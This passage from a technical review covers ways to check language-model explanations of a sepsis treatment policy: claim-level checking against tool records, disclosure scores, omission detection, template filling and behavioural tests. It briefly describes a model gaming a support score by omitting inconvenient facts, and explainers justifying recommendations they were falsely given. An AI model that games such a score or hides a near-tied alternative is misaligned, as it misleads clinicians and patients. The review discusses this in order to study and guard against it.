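The developer also has to decide how much rounding to allow. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes several policies, including an exact match, a match after rounding, and a looser match if the text includes a word such as "about". Rounding is risky when two treatments are nearly tied. If the check rounded to one decimal place, a false Q-value of 0.64 for B would match the true 0.60, and B would seem to be ahead of A.

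Words such as "narrowly" also need a definition. One option is to allow "narrowly" when the margin is smaller than its standard deviation across the networks. For A and B, the margin is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the check would accept "narrowly ahead" and reject "well ahead".

Causal claims are the hardest to check against the tool record. In the statement "The policy recommends A because the patient's mean blood pressure is 58 mmHg", the blood pressure value matches the record, but the causal claim fails because the attribution shows that blood pressure favoured B. If the attribution function never ran, nothing in the record supports the causal claim, and the software deletes it. "The fluid has overloaded the circulation" always fails as a reason for the recommendation, because no tool returns a physiological mechanism.

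Checking the sign matters because, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) notes, language models may reverse an attribution that seems counterintuitive. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) built a check for such errors. They had language models use a table of Shapley values to explain 100 classifier predictions, such as whether a person would have a stroke. A language model then extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from the explanation, and a simple rule compared them with the table. The model that wrote the explanation received a list of the errors and revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful explanations fell from 30 to 3.

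That is the checker's own count, and He and Martens did not look for unfaithful explanations that it had passed. They did find faithful ones that it had rejected because the language model misread the text. A majority vote among five models improved the results for four of the five writers. *How good is my story?* (2024), an earlier test of the same approach, found that the checker flagged 8 of 60 explanations. Only one flag was plainly the checker's mistake, and the other seven explanations were wrong or too ambiguous to read.

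Their rule for values also has a loophole, because the check counts a value as correct if the text uses "many" instead of a number. A treatment explainer could pass the same way by writing that A has "a high estimated value".

### Errors in splitting

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can produce a claim that the sentence didn't make. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to split summaries of hospital stays into simple claims, then compared each claim with the patient's notes. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that they showed no sign of various conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense.

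The same could happen to "A and B passed the filter with Q-values of 0.62 and 0.60" if the splitter gave A's value to B. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem, but a sentence that is half true and half false has no single correct verdict. Clinicians in the VeriFact study agreed more often about single claims than about sentences (88.5% against 84.7% for text written by a language model).

VeriFact also caught a summary that wrongly attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, when the notes gave a procedure as the reason. Notes often record why clinicians did something, but a tool record contains a reason for the policy's choice only if a function calculated one.

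### A support score and a disclosure score

Two scores summarise the result of the check:

support = claims that the record supports / all claims in the text

disclosure = required facts that the text states / all required facts

Suppose the explainer writes:

> The policy recommends A. Its average Q-value is 0.62, higher than C's 0.41, and all five networks rank A above C. The fluid given over the last four hours raised A's estimated value. The usual guideline target is a mean blood pressure of at least 65 mmHg.

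This contains six claims:

| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The policy recommends A | Value | Supported |
| A's average Q-value is 0.62 | Value | Supported |
| That is higher than C's, which is 0.41 | Comparison | Supported |
| All five networks rank A above C | Uncertainty | Supported |
| Previous fluid raised A's estimated value | Cause | Supported, by 0.05 |
| Guidelines aim for at least 65 mmHg | Clinical background | Absent from the record |

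The support score is 5/6, or 0.83. If the developer counts only claims about the policy, it is 5/5. The required facts tell a different story:

| Required fact | In the text? |
|---|---|
| The runner-up is B | No |
| A leads B by 0.02 | No |
| The support filter removed D, which had a higher Q-value | No |
| Two of the five networks rank B above A | No |

The disclosure score is 0/4. A clinician would read six reasonable statements, five of them backed by the record, without learning that B was almost as good by the policy's estimates. The accurate answer given earlier scores 4/4 because it includes B, the two Q-values, the networks' split and the removal of D.

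A language model can raise its support score by writing less. An explanation that says only "The policy recommends A" scores 1/1 for support but 0/4 for disclosure, so optimising only the support score would encourage omissions.

The list of required facts has to be specific. If it required only "a statement about uncertainty", the sentence about the five networks and C would satisfy it, although C was never a serious alternative. The software can fill in the specific facts for each patient from the record, which includes the treatments that the filter removed.

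Some omissions matter more than others. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a simple proportion can hide a missing safety-critical item, and that missing such an item should cap the whole score. For a treatment policy, an explanation that leaves out a nearly tied second-ranked treatment could count as a failure regardless of what else it includes.

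A score for how well an explanation covers the influential inputs would not replace this list. *NEURON* (2026) measures the share of total attribution that an explanation mentions, and reports 0.942 for its clinical narratives. By that measure, the six-claim text scores 42%, because it covers 0.05 of the 0.12 difference between A's Q-value and the average. Adding the blood pressure would raise the score to 100%, but the text would still not mention B.

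### Finding what is missing

A language model that checks an explanation for problems, often called a *judge*, is poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Random guessing would score the flawed note lower in half the pairs. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

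Rewording the prompt did not solve this. Performance improved when the system first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. Even so, the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which facts belong in a note. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which facts to include, using thousands of clinician-written summaries. They cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. No comparable collection of good explanations exists for treatment policies, so developers have to choose the required facts themselves, preferably with clinicians. But checking a short explanation for four listed facts with known values should be much easier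 than finding an omission in a clinical note.

### How often checkers are wrong

The rules can check figures, but checking free wording requires an entailment model or a judge. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens, an entailment model with eight billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. Across 12 sets of test claims, its average *macro-F1* was 86.4 out of 100, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck, an earlier specialised checker. F1 combines the share of true cases that a checker finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

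FaithLens gives a reason for each verdict, but its two labels don't distinguish claims that contradict the source from claims that are absent from it. The procedure above needs this distinction because the record contains the correct replacement for a contradicted figure but not for an invented mechanism. FaithLens's test sets also contain no explanations of treatment policies.

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to this task. It tested whether checkers could find errors in answers written after a successful tool call. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 had F1 scores of about 66 to 68 for locating the words that were wrong, but only 38 to 58 for detecting that an answer had left out something the user needed. In a sample of real answers from small language models, omissions were the most common error, at 32.7% of the faulty answers.

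Training helped a great deal. After training on similar examples, a model with only two billion parameters scored 79 for locating errors and 93 for omissions. The same model scored 44 and 13 when trained instead on errors in answers based on retrieved documents, so a hospital would probably need training examples from its own tools. These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because software inserted many of the errors and a checker can learn to recognize the traces this leaves. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the examples of one error type ended with "Would you like..." and removed this trace.

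Systems that check medical text also have uneven error rates. In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into discharge summaries, then compared sentences in the summaries with the patient's record. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked answers about heart disease against European guidelines, then reviewed every flag by hand.

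| System | Source of truth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Patient's notes | Matched the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of claims |
| Ye and colleagues | Patient's record | Found 90.9% of contradictions; 76.5% of its flags were right |
| Masimov and colleagues | Cardiology guidelines | 44.7% to 50.6% of its flags were real errors |

The 88.8% figure is high partly because most claims in the summaries were true, and clinicians agreed about those. When at least one of three clinicians judged a claim from a machine-written summary unsupported, agreement among them was only 34%. This makes it hard to measure how well a checker performs on unsupported claims, which are the ones it is meant to catch.

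Masimov and colleagues' checker was also unstable. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These percentages leave out any error that no run flagged. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the flags and repeated nearly half of the mistaken ones. Most of the real errors involved numbers or small differences in scope, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A rule with access to the right field would catch that kind of error in a treatment explanation every time, so the entailment model should handle only claims that rules can't check.

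### Blocking, rewriting and labelling

A wrong flag does little harm if a person reviews it, but software that acts on it can introduce errors into the text. In the cardiology study, a language model rewrote the claims that the checker had rejected. Only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but the rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained, sometimes by changing a correct claim.

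This is a reason to limit how much the language model rewrites. If the draft gives B's Q-value as 0.52, software can correct it to 0.60 without asking a language model to rewrite the sentence. The software then has to recheck any comparison that used the number, since "well ahead of B" would now be false. Deleting an unsupported reason is safer than asking the model for a better one, because it might give another textbook reason.

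Clinical background needs a different check. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a medical inference is not the same as a fabrication, and a check that deleted every statement missing from the tool record would remove useful guidance. A label such as "general guidance, not the policy's reason" would keep the blood-pressure target but separate it from the calculation. The software should still check the target against a guideline.

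Disagreement between checkers can help decide when to abandon a draft. Masimov and colleagues had a clinician review 100 claims that their checker had accepted. Of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A similar dispute over a treatment explanation could trigger a switch to the fixed template.

### Building the text from the record

Developers can also prevent errors instead of looking for them afterwards. In the method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, the language model writes the name of a field wherever a number belongs, and software fills in the value. For the running example, it might write:

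```text
A's average Q-value is {{ A.mean_q }}, compared with {{ B.mean_q }} for B.
```

The software replaces each reference with its value, producing "A's average Q-value is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for B". The language model doesn't copy the numbers itself, so it can't miscopy them. In the basketball summaries, over 99% of the references pointed to the right field. People checked text about 20% faster on average when the references were visible.

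With the language models of 2023, the method usually produced basketball summaries that were slightly less similar to the human-written ones than ordinary output was, and in some tests up to 4% of the texts contained a reference that the software couldn't fill. An unfilled reference leaves a visible gap, which is safer than a wrong dose or Q-value.

Solatorio adds a check when numbers are displayed. The language model attaches an identifier to each number, and the software that draws the page puts a mark beside the number only if it matches the record. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified", because only the software can add it. Numbers without an identifier still appear, but unmarked.

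Neither method controls the words around a number. The sentence "A gives the patient a {{ A.mean_q }} probability of survival" would contain the correct value, 0.62, but would still be false, because values under this reward can't be converted into probabilities of survival. A mark beside the number could even make the sentence more convincing.

Fixed sentences solve that problem for the facts they cover:

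```text
The policy recommends {{ recommended }}.
{{ runner_up }} is next, with a Q-value {{ margin }} lower.
{{ n_prefer_runner_up }} of {{ n_networks }} networks rank {{ runner_up }} higher.
The support filter removed these treatments with higher Q-values: {{ removed_higher }}.
```

If every field is mandatory, the software can display an explanation only if it names the runner-up, the margin, the networks' ranking and the removed treatments, so both scores are perfect by construction. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* similarly required a language model to look for a predefined list of clinically relevant items for patients with heart failure and link the details to the source documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy.

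A template can't cover every question, however. The one above doesn't explain how a new X-ray finding affects the recommendation or what "support" means. It also gives a near tie as much space as an obvious choice. A language model can adapt its explanation to the clinician's question and to how close the choice is, and can explain an unfamiliar term in the clinician's own context.

Letting the language model word the required facts freely has little benefit, because they are the same four facts each time and an error in any of them could change the decision. It makes sense to put them in fixed sentences at the top and let the model answer the particular question below, with numbers inserted by reference and the remaining claims checked. If the free text fails, the clinician still has the fixed sentences.

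### Agreement with a wrong record

A perfect support score shows only that the explanation agrees with the tool record. He and Martens state that they assume the table of Shapley values is a faithful account of the classifier. For a treatment policy, the corresponding assumption can be false even when the software has no bugs. An attribution function that fills in missing inputs from matched patients can attribute part of the policy's output to a measurement that the policy never received. If that measurement is mean blood pressure, the statement "Mean blood pressure raised A's estimated value" passes the check.

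A surrogate tree creates a similar problem. An entailment model might accept a test on the tree's path, such as "SOFA above 10", as the policy's own reason. A stricter rule would allow only the claim that a tree imitating the policy took that path. Finding out whether the policy itself responded to SOFA requires changing the inputs and seeing whether the recommendation changes, because comparing texts cannot establish this.

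## Testing explanations against the policy's behaviour

A treatment policy is a program, so a developer can run it on any patient state, including invented ones, and compare its output with the explanation. Before deployment, four tests can show whether explanations depend on the policy. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| What the developer changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
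| The recommendation given to the explainer | The explainer reports that the policy recommended something else |
| One tool's result | The matching sentence changes and the others don't |
| The patient feature that the explanation calls decisive | The policy's recommendation or margin changes |
| The patient | A reader of the explanation predicts the new recommendation more accurately |

The papers on the clinical systems described so far report none of these tests. The available results come from games, driving, and language models that explain their own answers.

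### Swapping the recommendation

In the running example, the policy recommends A. In a swap test, the developer tells the explainer that the policy recommends C and asks why, leaving the tools connected to the real policy. A good explainer looks up the recommendation and replies that it was A, at 0.62, with C far behind at 0.41, while a poor one explains why C suits the patient.

The main measure is the share of swaps that the explainer reports. The developer also needs unswapped cases with the same wording, to count false alarms. Suppose explainer X reports a swap in 90 of 100 swapped cases and 60 of 100 unswapped ones, while explainer Y reports one in 70 and 5. Subtracting the false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for X and 65 for Y, so Y is better even though it misses more swaps.

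The false recommendation should vary. C is easy to reject because its Q-value is low. B is harder to reject, since it is nearly tied with A and clinicians gave it most often. D has the highest Q-value, so an explainer that ignores the support filter will accept it.

The developer also has to decide how much of the record to falsify. If only the question names the wrong treatment, C, the explainer can discover the swap with one tool call. In a harder version, the tool also returns C as the recommendation but keeps the real Q-values and filter decisions, and the explainer has to notice that they don't lead to C. If the developer changed every field consistently, the explainer would have no inconsistency to detect.

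Raval and colleagues found that their explainers justified most of an agent's wrong actions. They asked why the agent chose an action, but did not try the neutral question of whether the action was consistent with the observed state. A swap test should use both wordings. If the explainer detects swaps only under the neutral wording, it can find the mismatch but doesn't check for one when asked for a reason.

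An explainer can pass a swap test just by comparing two treatment names. It could still cite low blood pressure as the reason for treatment A. The test also doesn't cover bad recommendations that the policy really made, such as treatment D in live use.

### Altering a tool result

To test whether the explainer uses its tools' results, the developer generates an explanation, changes one result, and generates another explanation for the same patient and question. In the running example, the attribution function returns a contribution of 0.04 towards A from previous fluid and 0.02 towards B from blood pressure. The developer swaps them, so that blood pressure contributes 0.04 towards A and previous fluid 0.02 towards B. The margin is still 0.02, so the record remains consistent, but an explainer that uses the attribution should now cite blood pressure instead of fluid. If it cites blood pressure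 both times, the attribution had no effect on the text.

The score is the share of alterations after which the matching sentence changes correctly. Language models often word the same answer differently, so the developer also needs several explanations from the unaltered record to see how much the wording varies between them. Another control is a change that shouldn't matter, such as raising C's Q-value from 0.41 to 0.43, which should not affect the comparison of A and B.

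Careless alterations to the record can make a good explainer fail the test. If A's Q-value drops to 0.52 but the record still lists A as the recommendation, a careful explainer will point out the contradiction instead of repeating the new number. Software should recalculate everything that depends on the altered value. In this example, B would become the recommendation, with a margin of 0.08.

Making a call can also influence an answer regardless of what the call returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studies this in models that zoom in on part of an image before answering a question about it. Zooming in may simply make a model more confident in its first guess. The experiment replaces the real close-up with a substitute and compares the effects:

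contribution of the result = shift with the real result − shift with the substitute

A difference of zero means the content of the close-up contributed nothing. An explainer might similarly sound more certain after calling a digital twin, whatever the twin predicted. The developer can detect this by comparing the explainer's wording after real predictions with its wording after substituted ones.

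The alteration test rewards an explainer for repeating whatever a tool returns. In *ToolGate* (2026), which also concerns images, a wrong tool output overturned a correct earlier answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The alteration test would count the same deference, a failure in that study, as a success. An explainer with a perfect score might therefore accept a simulated mean blood pressure of 81 alongside an inconsistent reading of 105/39. A separate set of impossible values that the explainer should object to would test for this weakness. Neither set can reveal a tool that misreports the policy.

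### Changing the feature that the explanation calls decisive

Suppose the explainer writes that the policy recommends A because the patient's mean blood pressure is 58 mmHg. To test this, software reruns the policy with one feature at a time set to a typical value. The results might be:

| Change | Q-value of A | Q-value of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.60 | A |
| Typical blood pressure | 0.56 | 0.51 | A |
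| Typical volume of previous fluid | 0.58 | 0.59 | B |

With a typical blood pressure, the policy still recommends A, and A's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.05. The low pressure therefore reduced A's lead, so the explanation is wrong. An explanation that cited previous fluid would pass this test.

The rerun has to include the support filter, because behaviour probabilities also depend on the patient's state. If the change in fluid reduced A's probability from 0.08 to 0.04, the filter would remove A and the policy would recommend B, even if A still had the higher Q-value. Previous fluid would then have changed the recommendation because clinicians rarely chose A in similar cases, not because of estimated benefit. The developer should check that the explanation gives the correct reason.

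Over many patients, the developer can compare the features that influenced the recommendation with those the explanations mentioned. Invented counts for 100 features might look like this:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the recommendation | 30 | 20 |
| Changing it does not | 10 | 40 |

The explanations mention 30 of the 50 influential features, or 60%. An explainer could raise this figure to 100% by listing every feature, so Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use the correlation between influence and mention instead. For a table of this kind, it is

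φ = (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 0.41

where the numbers under the root are the row and column totals. Perfect agreement scores 1. Mentioning everything scores zero, as does mentioning nothing.

Cheah and colleagues inserted words into questions for language models, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the model's explanation mentioned the insertion. Supervised training taught two small models to predict which insertions changed their answers, but the models still struggled to mention those words in their explanations. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for matching what they mentioned to what influenced their answers raised the correlation between the two from near zero to as much as 0.66. The models' difficulty mentioning words they could identify as influential is a reason to test a treatment explainer's finished text even when an attribution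 function has supplied the right features.

Counting only changed recommendations can mislead. When A and B are nearly tied, a small change in almost any feature may reverse their order, while a lead of 0.30 might hold under every change. The developer should therefore also record how far the margin moved and set a threshold for a meaningful change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, set two thresholds when they tested explanations of language models' behaviour by editing prompts. They counted an edit as influential if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as uninfluential if the change was at most 15 points. They dropped edits that fell between the two thresholds.

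In one case, the language model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code adds two parameters named "max" and "min" in a way that doesn't match their names. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, which supports the explanation that the names misled the model. For comparison, they used edits that had seemed promising but had little effect. The equivalent comparison for a treatment policy would change features that a textbook suggests but the policy barely uses, because an explainer is most likely to cite those by mistake.

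Searching over states avoids having to choose a single "typical" value. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) find the smallest change to a state that alters a reinforcement-learning policy's action, and the surrounding region of states where the action stays the same. If that region included every possible blood pressure for this patient, with the other features held fixed, changing blood pressure alone could never change the recommendation. Their search is exact because it covers states made of discrete values. A sepsis policy with 38 mostly continuous inputs would need a coarser grid or an approximate search.

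Changing one feature at a time can miss features that influence the recommendation. Suppose a policy gives a vasopressor if lactate is above 4 or mean pressure is below 60, and a patient meets both conditions. Correcting only one leaves the recommendation unchanged, so neither would appear to matter. The developer must change both to see the effect. Changing related features together also helps to avoid combinations of values that no real patient could have.

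### Predicting the policy's choice for another patient

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the policy will do in another case. The test has four steps:

1. Show a predictor one patient and the policy's recommendation.
2. Show a second, similar patient and ask what the policy will recommend.
3. Repeat the question with the explanation of the first recommendation.
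4. Run the policy on the second patient and score both predictions.

The predictor can be a person or a language model. The second patient is necessary because the explanation already gives the recommendation for the first.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the result with the *normalised simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

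The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves. A gain of 1 means that every prediction is right with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation made no difference, and a negative gain means that it made predictions worse. We normalise because an extra 12 percentage points is a bigger achievement from 85% than from 60%.

Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs of patients. The policy's recommendation differs between the two patients in half of the pairs and stays the same in the others. As a control, the developer also gives the predictor a passage of general sepsis advice that contains nothing about the policy. The numbers of correct predictions might be:

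| Text given to the predictor | Recommendation differs (100 pairs) | Recommendation stays the same (100 pairs) | All pairs | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 120 (60%) | |
| General sepsis advice | 44 | 88 | 132 (66%) | 15% |
| Explanation | 60 | 84 | 144 (72%) | 30% |

The gain from the explanation is (0.72 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 30%. General advice produces half of that gain, so only the other half is evidence that the explanation conveyed something about this policy. The explanation improved predictions when the recommendation changed but made them slightly worse when it didn't. If the developer had drawn pairs at random from a hospital where the recommendation rarely changes, the explanation might have seemed useless or harmful.

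Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models' explanations of their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The second case in each pair usually came from the same real dataset as the first and differed in at most two features, which kept it plausible and close enough for the explanation to apply. Five other language models predicted the explaining model's answer to the second case. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. This normalised gain averaged 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

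However, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 explained that a self-driving car should carry straight on because the model preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases. A developer of a treatment explainer should therefore read the misleading explanations individually, starting with those about high doses.

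The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. These external explanations helped less:

| Model that gave the answer | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from an external explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

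A treatment explainer is also external, since it did not make the recommendation. The small loss in this table probably understates the difficulty of its task. Language models learn from similar text, so one model's reasons for diagnosing heart disease may well resemble another's. A network trained on intensive-care records has no such overlap in training with the explainer. However, a treatment explainer can read the policy's Q-values and attributions, while the external models in the table had no tools. Whether tools make up for the difference has to be measured for each system.

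*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested AXIS, a system closer in design to a treatment explainer. AXIS explains the actions of simulated cars controlled by a separate planning program. Its language model can have the simulation rerun with a car removed or acting differently, observe the result, and repeat this for up to ten rounds. Another language model, Claude 3.5, then read the explanation and picked the car's goal and next action, each from four options. It also rated the explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one written by the researchers.

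| Explanation from | Correctness rating | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 with AXIS | 3.23 | 73% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with AXIS | 3.18 | 73% | 45% |
| Llama 70B with AXIS | 3.59 | 64% | 64% |
| o4-mini with AXIS | 4.23 | 68% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with AXIS | 4.00 | 50% | 50% |

By the formula above, GPT-4.1's explanations had a gain of 43% for the next action. DeepSeek-R1's explanations were rated much higher for correctness but had a gain of −6%. The experiment covers only ten driving scenarios and the standard errors are about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The mismatch between ratings and gains is still a reason not to use ratings in place of a prediction test. Gyevnár and colleagues also picked the highest-rated explanation from each series of rounds, which favours AXIS on the ratings.

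An explanation can lead to good predictions of the policy's actions and still contain false statements. When Zhang and colleagues had people predict the moves of search-and-rescue agents, invented facts in the explanations did not significantly reduce accuracy. A predictor can use the helpful part of an explanation and ignore a false blood pressure reading. Catching such errors requires the check against the tool record.

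Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour is useful because it measures what the explanation conveys. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the predictions themselves aren't useful to anyone who can just run the model. They gave a predictor the output of three tools that read a language model's internal activity, and none of them improved its predictions over the conversation alone. The outputs usually described both the feature and the resulting behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A treatment explainer that lists a patient's lactate beside the recommended dose, without stating whether the lactate affected the dose, could be equally unhelpful.

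*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a measure of whether a person can identify a change in the state that would make an agent choose a particular action. Here, the predictor would read why the policy recommends treatment A, then describe a change in the patient's state that would lead it to recommend B. The developer would make that change and rerun the policy to check the answer. This test is harder to pass by repeating the most common treatment, though a predictor with medical knowledge may still guess correctly when the policy follows ordinary practice.

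### Exact answers from a model checker

Model checking can supply the correct answers for a test when the environment is a known table of states, actions and probabilities. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used it to grade three language models in seven small environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a job-scheduling task and the control of a dam. The questions concerned facts that an explanation might rely on:

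- which action is best or worst in this state
- how likely success is from here
- which of two states is safer
- whether a group of states includes a dead end, from which success is impossible

The software favoured hard questions. For the best action, for instance, it chose states where few of the available actions were optimal. The models received a written description of the environment and had no tools. They passed this share of the hard cases:

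| Language model | Hard cases passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |
| Random guessing | 51% |

On randomly chosen cases, Gemma 3 1B scored 55%, about the same as guessing. Selecting the cases made a modest difference overall: the selected cases were harder in 75 of 220 comparisons, easier in 61 and equally hard in 84. Scores varied greatly between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle but 59% on job scheduling, where guessing scored 53%. The river crossing is a famous puzzle, so the model may have memorised parts of the solution, as GPT-5 seemed to do with Lunar Lander.

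Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails these questions can't give well-grounded explanations of any policy in that environment. This is convincing for a model without tools, but an explainer that can look up the Q-values doesn't have to work out the best action itself. Passing isn't enough to show that a model can explain a particular policy, because the questions are about optimal behaviour and that policy may act differently.

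The same method can test explanations of a given policy, such as the sepsis policy that Gross checked. A developer could ask an explainer with tools, "Under this policy, how likely is this patient to reach a state with a high SOFA score?" and grade the reply automatically. When the only reward is 1 for survival and there is no discounting, the exact survival probabilities are also the correct Q-values for the table. Comparing them with the Q-values the explainer reports could therefore expose a value that the network learned wrongly and the explainer repeated accurately.

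### Using an explanation to repair a faulty policy

Understanding a machine can also mean being able to fix it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark called EvalXRL on this principle. The researchers deliberately break a reinforcement-learning agent, then give a language model that writes code the agent's program and one explanation method. The coding model investigates, changes the program and submits a repair. The repaired agent's performance determines the score:

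repair score = (repaired − broken) / (undamaged − broken)

The main score, for repair, is limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a sepsis policy in a simulator achieves 87% survival when undamaged, 77% when broken and 85% after the repair. The repair recovers 8 of the 10 lost percentage points, so it scores 0.8. If the coding model reaches 82% without any explanation, it scores 0.5, and the explanation method gets credit only for the remaining 0.3. The researchers will also test the coding model when it is told what the fault is, to see how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

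One planned fault sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. In a sepsis policy with this fault, a reward twelve steps away would count for about half a millionth of its full value instead of 89%. Splitting the Q-values by when the rewards arrive would reveal the fault quickly, because nearly all of each value would come from the next few hours. A list of influential features might correctly include lactate and blood pressure but still direct the coding model to the wrong part of the program. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse than no explanation would, because it will report something true that isn't the cause of the fault.

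EvalXRL has no results yet, but there is some earlier evidence that explanations can help people find faults. Rachum and colleagues cite work by Olson and colleagues on a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. After non-experts saw how small changes to the screen would alter the agent's action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

The benchmark is designed for developers, and a clinician can't retrain a policy while treating a patient. It also requires a way to measure performance without endangering anyone, which for treatment means using a simulator that has its own errors. The researchers acknowledge that a score might depend on how well they document a method. It might also depend on a language model's ability to use output that a person would find unreadable.

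### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for *self-explanations*, in which a language model explains its own decision. They give several reasons. The same model can give different answers to the same input. A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, may change the answer. Removing information from the input may change nothing, because the model fills the gap from memory. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision being explained.

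When the policy and the explainer are separate, these problems affect them differently:

| Problem | Policy | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Different output from the same input | Absent if the policy always picks the highest-ranked treatment | Present, so the test needs repeated runs |
| Sensitivity to wording | Absent, because the input is numbers | Present, so the test needs several wordings |
| Gaps filled from memory | No textbook knowledge, but unrealistic states can give meaningless values | Present, and the tool-alteration test looks for it |
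| Explaining changes the decision | Absent if the policy finishes first | Not applicable |

The feature test benefits most, because its result comes from rerunning the policy and a language model only has to supply the claim. If the policy always gives the same treatment in the same state, inconsistency doesn't limit how well its behaviour can be predicted. In the tests of Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, Qwen3-32B was so inconsistent that even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question could have reached a gain of only 78%.

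This advantage depends on rerunning exactly the same policy. Qin and colleagues' system keeps learning from new patients, so the developer has to save each version, along with the software that fills in missing measurements and the rule that makes the final choice. If a later version recommends B for the unchanged patient, the developer can't tell from the test whether a changed blood pressure or the retraining caused the difference. Running the later version on the unchanged patient first would reveal this problem.

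Even perfect reruns show only how the policy behaves on the states the developer tries. As with the surrogate tree, a policy that responds to SOFA and one that responds to lactate may behave identically on every patient in the test set. The developer can tell them apart by running the policy on a patient with a high SOFA score and normal lactate, such as someone with failing kidneys but good circulation. Someone has to think of that case first, and an explanation that names SOFA is a good reason to look for it.

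## How clinicians respond to explained recommendations

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still leave a clinician's decision unchanged, or change it for the worse. In several experiments, intensive care clinicians saw sepsis treatment recommendations with explanations attached. Most of these experiments used software-generated charts or fixed text as explanations. Trials of language models in medicine mostly concern diagnosis, and nobody appears to have tested how clinicians respond to a language model's explanations of a treatment policy when some of the recommendations are deliberately wrong.

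### More confidence, little more agreement

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed recommendations from a replica of the AI Clinician to 24 intensive care clinicians in a US hospital system. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or keep the fluids and vasopressors of four real patients. The researchers picked moments when the policy's recommendation differed from the treatment that clinicians had most often given. Each patient came with a different display, in this order:

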